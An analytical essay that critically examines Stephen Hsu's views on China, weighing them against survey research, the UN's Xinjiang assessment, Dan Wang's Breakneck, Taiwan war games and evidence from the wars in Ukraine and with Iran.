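Hsu told Alf that many Chinese, when surveyed, call their country democratic. They believe their local Party representatives do more or less what ordinary people want, and that those representatives then choose the people above them. He broke off to say "I'm not saying I agree with this view", so critics shouldn't attribute the view to him. But he added that one could argue American policy doesn't reflect what the average American wants.

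He is right about the surveys. In the Alliance of Democracies' *Democracy Perception Index* for 2022, 83% of Chinese respondents said their country was democratic, compared with 49% of Americans. Hsu mentioned Harvard, but its best-known survey in China asked about satisfaction with government, not democracy. Edward Cunningham, Tony Saich and Jessie Turiel reported in *Understanding CCP Resilience* (2020) that 93% of people were satisfied with the central government in 2016, but only about 70% with their township government, which they know from direct experience.

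Whether people answer honestly is another matter. Hsu (2026), in *Industrial Maximalism and Its Discontents*, told the writer Dan Wang that ordinary Chinese know there are topics it is best not to talk about. Political scientists try to get round this with a list experiment, which works as follows:

1. They divide respondents at random into two groups.
2. One group sees, say, three harmless statements. Each person reports how many he or she agrees with, but not which.
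3. The other group sees the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the Party.
4. Chance decided who got which list, so both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often. Any difference between their average counts comes from the sensitive statement.

If the short list averaged 1.8 and the long one 2.4, about 60% of people would agree with the sensitive statement. The researchers could not tell whether a particular person agreed with it, unless that person agreed with all four statements or with none.

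Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick ran such experiments for *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). When people were asked directly, more than 90% backed the Party, but with lists, support was between 50% and 70%. The researchers treat even that as an upper limit, since some people may not trust the lists either. But people may also count carelessly when a list is longer, which would make support look lower than it is.

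These figures measure support for the Party, so they can't be used to directly correct the 83% figure for people who call China democratic, but they suggest that caution explains a good part of any near-unanimous answer. Hsu's more modest claim, that the average person in China is pretty happy with the government, holds up better. When he made it to Wang, who is much more critical of the Party, Wang agreed.

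### Censorship and Xinjiang

In Manifold's *China Today* (2024), Hsu and Victor, a founder who had run a company in Beijing for seven years, spent a segment of about nine minutes on free expression. He came back to the subject with Wang. Hsu said that people raised in the West think a country is greater and stronger when dissidents can air their views and citizens can criticise what the government has done. He then gave the reply a Chinese nationalist would make, that a country under siege can't risk this yet.

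Hsu worries less about the effect of censorship on science. He remembers the Soviet physicists who came to America around 1991, nostalgic for a system in which they were fed, paid and left alone as long as they didn't write about the wheat harvest. He calls the connection between politics and scientific output "very tenuous". Wang agreed that authoritarian states can do excellent science if they fund it, but said a genius would do even better where he could also criticise the harvest.

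Hsu's evidence comes from physicists who had done well, and physics is an easy subject to keep out of politics. Medicine is not always so easy. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid. Pressure on universities has also grown under Xi. Melbourne Asia Review's *Freedom of thought under fire in China* describes several leading universities removing freedom of thought from their charters and formally declaring allegiance to Party doctrine.

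The charge of flattery is strongest on Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. Hsu discussed it with Carl Zha, a podcaster born in Chongqing, in the early weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Hsu said there had been terrorist attacks, then a crackdown, and "probably human rights abuses". But he dismissed the charge of genocide, citing travellers' videos and arguing that if the state had locked up a tenth of the population, almost everyone else would know a victim and the strain would be visible. His theory was that American government money reaches researchers and campaign groups, perhaps without their knowledge, friendly journalists cover their work, and soon nobody questions the story. He based this on what he had seen of such funding at his first company.

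Zha made the more detailed claims. He said the usual figure of a million detainees was an extrapolation, in one case from interviews in eight villages. He called the camps "deradicalization centers", though he conceded that keeping people there full time was "basically incarceration". He also argued that a limit on births that applied to everyone could not be genocide. Hsu didn't challenge any of this, and added that the Uyghur population had always grown faster than the Han Chinese majority and still did.

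On 31 August 2022 the UN human rights office published its own assessment. It did not call what had happened genocide, and it said it could not confirm the total number of detainees. Hsu and Zha therefore had a point about the two most quoted claims. But the office concluded that China had detained people arbitrarily on a large scale, at least from 2017 to 2019. It found allegations of torture and sexual violence credible, and said the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing rejected the assessment.

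Hsu's theory about American money can't discredit these findings, because the office used Chinese laws, official documents and statistics as well as interviews with 40 former residents. By the government's own figures, Xinjiang's birth rate fell from about 16 per thousand people in 2017 to about 8 in 2019. In 2018 doctors there carried out 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people, compared with 32 in China as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with a birth policy that treats everyone alike. Hsu may still have been right that the Uyghur population was growing faster than the Han, but a young population has few deaths, so it could do that even while births fell sharply.

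He was speaking before the assessment came out, but newspapers had been publishing leaked Chinese government documents about the camps since 2019, and he gave them less weight than holiday videos. "Probably human rights abuses" was much too mild even then.

### Dan Wang and the cost of engineers in charge

Wang covered Chinese technology for an investment research firm from 2017 to 2023, living in Beijing, Hong Kong and Shanghai. His book *Breakneck* (2025) contrasts China, an "engineering state", with the "lawyerly society" of the United States. He admires what the engineers build but criticizes them for treating the population as one more thing to engineer.

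In *Breakneck*, Wang traces the one-child policy partly to Song Jian, a missile scientist who applied the mathematics of control systems to population forecasts. The leadership reduced a complicated problem to a simple rule, and local officials enforced it on women's bodies. Official statistics record more than 20 million sterilisations in 1983 alone. Wang sees the same thinking in zero-Covid, which he lived through. He told Hsu that the target was in the policy's name and left no room for argument about what it meant. In spring 2022 the authorities confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months, and many struggled to get food. In December the government dropped the policy almost overnight, with many old people still not fully vaccinated.

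Both cases fit Hsu's warning about a leader with a wrong idea. They also suggest that a good promotion system can make a bad policy worse, a problem he leaves out. Officials who compete to meet Beijing's targets will pursue a harmful target as energetically as a useful one.

Hsu and Wang also discussed industrial maximalism, which grew out of an online movement of the early 2010s known as the Industrial Party. Its members blamed China's past humiliations on backward technology and wanted technocrats to organise society around catching up. One of their favourite texts is a collaborative novel in which modern Chinese travel back to the Ming dynasty to industrialise the island of Hainan. Hsu said some close observers think the government now behaves as if it had adopted the movement's idea. Speaking as a believer would, he argued that China is already in an undeclared war and can relax once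 nobody threatens it. Industrial maximalism is hard on investors because fierce competition keeps profits low. Wang gave this as one reason why Shanghai's main share index has changed little overall in twenty years, which Hsu said dismayed him.

Wang and Hsu disagreed most about whether the Party would ever relax. Wang suspects it won't, because it trains its leaders to see every day as a life-and-death struggle, and he would like them to start relaxing now. Hsu replied that America got over its own paranoid period under McCarthy, and that nobody knows whether China will do the same. So far the evidence favours Wang, since the Party has tightened its control as China has grown stronger.

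Wang said that China went from a "century of humiliation" by foreigners to a quarter century of self-humiliation under Mao, with tens of millions dead. Hsu said the suffering should not be minimised, but that nationalists forgive harm done by their own side, especially after the economic miracle that followed. Wang answered that nobody else has to accept that reasoning.

Hsu also finds the idea of a country run by lawyers "shockingly bad", because lawyers will argue either side without caring which is true. Wang replied that scientists can establish that the planet is warming but not what a society should do about it, and that he wants economists, lawyers and humanists involved as well. Hsu largely conceded the point, saying that such choices need a sophisticated legal system, civil society and debate.

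Hsu and Wang were closer on the insecurity of China's elite. Hsu cited Wang's observation that a businessman may thrive under a senior official's protection and lose everything when that official falls. Wang added that the Party had disciplined around a million officials in the previous year, and that people who can get their children into American universities, including Xi, tend to do so. For the people who have them, the factional ties that Shih, Adolph and Liu describe can end a career as well as advance it. Hsu said he knew many people who felt the opposite and thought this was the time to go back to China. He thinks that if a tenth of China's ablest people leave, it will still have more talent than America, but that losing half would be another matter. He doesn't claim to know how many will leave, and he keeps asking the Chinese researchers he meets in Silicon Valley.

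## Is he naive about what the Chinese state wants?

In his 2024 conversation with Alf, Hsu advised Americans to accept a more powerful China. He argued that Washington probably can't contain China without a third world war, and that the United States can stay extremely prosperous as China's influence grows. The advice also assumes that China won't use its strength to seriously harm Americans or countries they care about. Hsu's support for this assumption is scattered across several interviews. He told Hanania that China's leaders feel the West has long had them under siege and don't think they can relax, which makes their military build-up sound defensive. In April 2025 he said that China had not focused on projecting military power, and that a Chinese takeover of Europe was even more "farfetched" than a Russian one. In January 2026, in Manifold's *Geopolitics 2026, crossover with Seeking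 Truth From Facts podcast*, he said the build-up did not yet threaten America's existence, because even if the United States lost its dominance of the western Pacific, two oceans would protect it and it would still dominate its own hemisphere.

The hawks who dispute these premises are answering a position that many people hold, not Hsu in particular. Against the first premise, they argue that they don't need to stop China's growth, only to deter certain acts, above all an invasion of Taiwan, by making them look hopeless. Matt Pottinger, a former senior White House official, makes this argument in *The Boiling Moat*, a book on defending Taiwan. According to the Hoover Institution's summary (2024), its recommendations include more military technology and a "warrior ethos" modelled on Israel's. On a Lawfare podcast, the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that the United States should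 first concentrate on winning the security competition to prevent a war. The historian Odd Arne Westad, who was more worried, compared the present to the years before 1914 and wanted the two governments to keep talking.

The Cold War is the obvious precedent for Beckley's view. The United States contained the Soviet Union for four decades without a third world war, though it fought in Korea and Vietnam and came close to disaster over Cuba. Hsu could answer that the Soviet Union never had China's factories, and he often points out that China's shipbuilding industry is far larger than any other country's. That is a good reason to doubt that America can outbuild China, but a weaker one to doubt that it can help hold one strait. Hsu also told Alf that most of the US government would openly say it is trying to contain China, but President Biden said in Hanoi in September 2023 that he didn't want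 to.

Rush Doshi, who went on to work on China policy in Biden's White House, gives the best-known hawkish account of China's aims in *The Long Game* (2021). He reads decades of Party documents as evidence of a plan to displace American power. He argues that China's leaders saw the United States as their main threat after the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, and quietly tried to blunt its power in Asia. In his account, they began building a regional order of their own after the 2008 financial crisis, and have wanted to lead the world since about 2016. Doshi thinks this could eventually mean American troops leaving Japan and South Korea, the end of American alliances in Asia, and unification with Taiwan.

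Doshi and Hsu both think that fear of the United States drives Chinese strategy. But a defensive motive doesn't guarantee modest aims, because a government that feels threatened may well try to push its rival out of the region. Americans might stay rich even if everything Doshi describes happened, but Hsu's second premise leaves out what the Japanese, Koreans and Taiwanese would lose.

Hsu's own account of 2025 suggests that American prosperity isn't entirely safe either. When Donald Trump raised tariffs, China eventually responded by restricting exports of rare earths, which American arms makers and car factories need. Hsu called this a huge problem for the United States, and wondered whether Beijing had imposed the restrictions too early. Because China was retaliating, the episode isn't evidence that it wants to make Americans poor, but it does show that their prosperity depends partly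 on Beijing's goodwill. A more dominant China would have more ways to apply pressure.

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, is a more awkward opponent for Hsu, who has admired his work for years. Both men call themselves realists, but in Mearsheimer's field realism is a theory about why states compete. He told Hsu in 2020 that because no higher authority can rescue states, and no state can be sure what another intends, especially in the future, every great power tries to become as strong as it can, whether or not it is a democracy. Hsu himself offered an example, saying that a more democratic China might still want to restore its old greatness and end up fighting the United States.

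If Mearsheimer is right, it hardly matters whether China's present leaders mean well. The Hoover Institution's *John Mearsheimer On The Inevitable US-China Rivalry* (2021) presents his case that the United States made the biggest strategic blunder in recent history by helping China to grow through engagement. Hsu could reply that Mearsheimer's theory is only an approximation, as he said in the 2020 interview. The theory also implies that China will arm itself against any attempt at containment. But Hsu can't rebut it with evidence of China's good intentions, because the next leader may have different ones.

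### Why Americans fear China

Hsu accepts worst-case military planning but thinks others inflate the fear it produces. He blames the press and the CIA, as well as arms companies, which want a good enemy so they can sell hypersonic weapons "at a billion dollars a shot". As evidence that racism plays a part, he cites the American panic over Japan in the 1980s. Washington treated Toshiba somewhat as it later treated Huawei, even though Japan was a democracy with about half America's population. He expects a much bigger reaction to China. He recommends *War Without Mercy*, John Dower's history of the Pacific war, to anyone who wants to know how ferocious a conflict between Westerners and Asians can become.

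Even if all this is true, China could still be dangerous, since an arms company profits from a real enemy as much as from an imaginary one. Based on what he told Hanania, Hsu would probably reply that he never called the danger imaginary and objects only to the "extra step" by which the media and the CIA try to sway public opinion. He could also argue that if Americans panicked about Japan, an ally, in the 1980s, their panic about China is poor evidence that China is hostile. That inference is fair, but hawks such as Doshi rely on Chinese documents and weapons rather than American opinion polls. And unlike China, Japan then had no nuclear weapons and wasn't threatening to take over a neighbour.

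Racism also does little to explain why other Asian countries are afraid of China. In 2023 the Philippines gave American forces access to four more of its bases. India moved closer to Washington after 20 of its soldiers died fighting Chinese troops in the Himalayas in 2020. Hsu told Hanania that almost all Asians know the West would like to keep them down, but some Asian governments clearly worry more about Beijing. He also treats Chinese distrust of the West as an understandable result of history, but attributes much American distrust of China to profit, ignorance and prejudice.

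### Taiwan

China openly seeks unification with Taiwan, and a law it passed in 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if peaceful unification becomes impossible. The arguments are about whether China could take the island and how much the United States should risk to prevent it.

Hsu told Hanania in February 2022 that he was unsure how a landing would go, since landing a large army from the sea is hard for anybody. He was confident that American aircraft carriers would have to stay away. In January 2024, on Manifold, he explained why to TP Huang:

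1. A satellite or drone finds the carrier, and China launches a ballistic missile from the mainland, perhaps 1,500 kilometres away.
2. The missile takes about ten minutes to arrive. A carrier at full speed moves roughly ten kilometres in that time.
3. The missile's own sensor therefore has to find a very large ship inside a circle of about ten kilometres' radius, which Hsu considers a solvable problem.
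4. The ship's defenders have to predict the path of something that is manoeuvring at perhaps seven times the speed of sound. A small error in position or timing makes them miss.

China can also keep firing from land long after a ship has run out of ammunition. TP Huang estimated that a Chinese hypersonic missile costs about $2 million and an American one about $50 million. But a strike depends on many steps working. An enemy can jam the satellites, set out decoys or attack the communications between them, and China has never tried the whole sequence in a war.

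The best-known public war game, *The First Battle of the Next War*, supports much of this. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published it in January 2023. Players fought out a 2026 Chinese landing on Taiwan 24 times under varying assumptions. Hsu told TP Huang that the Americans lost two or possibly three carriers in every scenario, even though the designers admitted to making American missile defences unrealistically good. But he didn't mention that the landing failed in most of the games, largely because American submarines and long-range bombers wrecked the invasion fleet. In those games the United States and its partners still lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. China won when Taiwan had to fight alone.

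Other analysts are less sure that submarines could save Taiwan. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, agrees with Hsu that carriers and airfields are vulnerable. It expects submarines to do most of the fighting but doubts that they have enough firepower to change the outcome. Speakers on another Lawfare podcast thought that the United States could still inflict heavy losses on an invading force and turn the invasion into a long war, which gives Beijing a reason to prefer a blockade or subversion.

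Hsu thinks recent wars have proved him right about missiles. The US Navy fought the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, but failed to reopen the Red Sea to normal shipping. In April 2026 Hsu called the war with Iran the "first missile war", noting that American carriers were staying one or two thousand miles away and that Iran had destroyed billion-dollar radars. He also thought America was running out of interceptors. As the war neared six months, the Hoover Institution's *Endless Summer* raised the similar concern that the American military might be overextended and under-supplied.

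American carriers' caution off Iran suggests that admirals take missiles seriously, which supports Hsu's forecast that carriers will stay away from Taiwan. It doesn't establish his further claim that any carrier group that comes close will probably be lost. The Houthis attacked American warships for more than a year, up to the truce of May 2025, without hitting one. Hsu accepted in April 2026 that the United States might eventually defeat China, though only after an "extremely bloody and costly" war.

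Hsu argues that China could blockade Taiwan by announcing that it will attack any oil tanker within 1,000 kilometres of the island and then hitting one, which would stop commercial shipping. Taiwan keeps only about ten days' worth of natural gas. The Iran war makes his argument more believable. Iran stopped most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz with missiles and drones, and the podcast that released the episode *Why China Can’t Blockade Taiwan* reported that the strait was still closed three weeks into the war.

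Hsu went too far, though, when he said that the United States had no countermeasure short of nuclear war. *Lights Out?*, a 2025 CSIS report on 26 war games about a blockade, found that American-escorted convoys could get supplies through, but with heavy losses and a serious risk of escalation. The United States could also stop oil tankers bound for China. Hsu says China has stored 1.4 billion barrels, almost a year's worth. But China imports about 11 million barrels a day, so the stockpile would replace those imports for only about four months, or somewhat longer if Russian oil kept coming.

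Hsu told Hanania that Washington think tanks favor defending Taiwan mainly to reassure other allies and so keep America dominant in Asia. He thought a president who had to risk a world war for that might decide to "let them have Taiwan". Caverley (2025) partly supports this view, arguing that holding Taiwan would change the wider balance very little because China's mainland missiles already threaten American ships and allied territory. It would, however, let China cover more of the Philippine Sea with cheap short-range weapons, and Caverley adds that the United States has other reasons to deter an invasion. Collins and Erickson (2024) disagree in *Annexation of Taiwan*, calling annexation a defeat from which America and its allies could not retreat.

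Taiwan also makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips. A war there would damage the American prosperity that Hsu takes for granted, and a Chinese takeover would put the factories, if they survived, under Beijing's control. But fighting for Taiwan could destroy the factories as surely as losing it could. *How a U.S.-China War Would Unfold* (Bateman and Hooper, 2026) predicts that such a war would be catastrophic for all sides. Hsu sees that as a reason to give way, while Pottinger sees it as a reason to arm.

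By January 2026 Hsu believed that Washington was already giving way. He said Trump's officials expected to lose a war in the western Pacific and were planning for "Fortress Americas" instead. Trump's National Security Strategy of December 2025 puts the western hemisphere first, but it also calls deterring a conflict over Taiwan a priority and promises a military that can stop aggression anywhere along the island chain that includes Taiwan and Japan. Hsu may be right about what officials privately believe, but their published strategy doesn't concede the region.

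Hsu would rather see no war at all. He once spent a sabbatical year in Taipei, and his wife is from Taiwan. He told TP Huang that as China grows stronger, the Taiwanese may see the "handwriting on the wall" and negotiate, though he admitted that this might be wishful thinking and that young Taiwanese feel less and less Chinese. Fewer than one in ten Taiwanese tell pollsters they want unification. If they accepted a settlement because they saw no way to resist, it would avoid a war, but a hawk would call it coercion.

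Hsu's explanation of China's nuclear build-up involves much the same danger that hawks warn about. He thinks Beijing wants roughly a thousand warheads that can reach the United States so that, if China wins a conventional war in the western Pacific, Washington can't use nuclear threats to reverse the victory.

### His judgement of Russia

Hsu also assessed Russia's forces in the 2022 interview, about three weeks before they invaded Ukraine. He said that in a war with NATO, Russia could destroy the alliance's headquarters, fuel stores and main ports with conventional missiles. In his view, America had better fighter planes, but Russian missiles would hit the airbases right away. He expected many thousands of deaths on the first day and thought it ridiculous to provoke Russia over Ukraine.

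Russia has not fought NATO, so the invasion can't settle whether he was right about that war, but it does provide evidence about his assumptions on missiles. Russia fired hundreds of them in the first weeks and hit many airfields, yet Ukraine moved its planes around and kept flying. In May 2023 Ukraine used an American Patriot system to shoot down a Kinzhal, which Russia had advertised as an unstoppable hypersonic missile. The Kinzhal is less manoeuvrable than China's newest gliding weapons, so this is only modest evidence about them. The war supports Hsu's view on ships. In April 2022 Ukraine, which had hardly any navy left, sank the flagship of Russia's Black Sea fleet with missiles fired from land.

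Hsu has changed his mind about some of this, without saying that he misjudged Russia. In January 2024 he said nobody would have predicted two years earlier exactly how the fighting would go, and in 2026 he called Russia's slow advance "amazing" and attributed it mainly to drones. By April 2025 he thought Western Europe could easily defend itself if it spent more, though Russia might threaten the Baltic states. He had been slower to accept the scale of Russian losses. In September 2024 he told Alf he didn't believe NATO's casualty figures, and suggested perhaps 50,000 Russians had died. By that month, journalists from the BBC and the Russian outlet Mediazona had confirmed about 70,000 deaths by name.

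Hsu paid close attention to what Russia's weapons could do and much less to how well its army would use them. He may be making the same mistake about China, which has not fought a major war since 1979. His case depends heavily on the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. In 2023 Xi replaced the force's top commanders during a corruption purge, and in January 2024 Bloomberg reported that American intelligence had found Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel.
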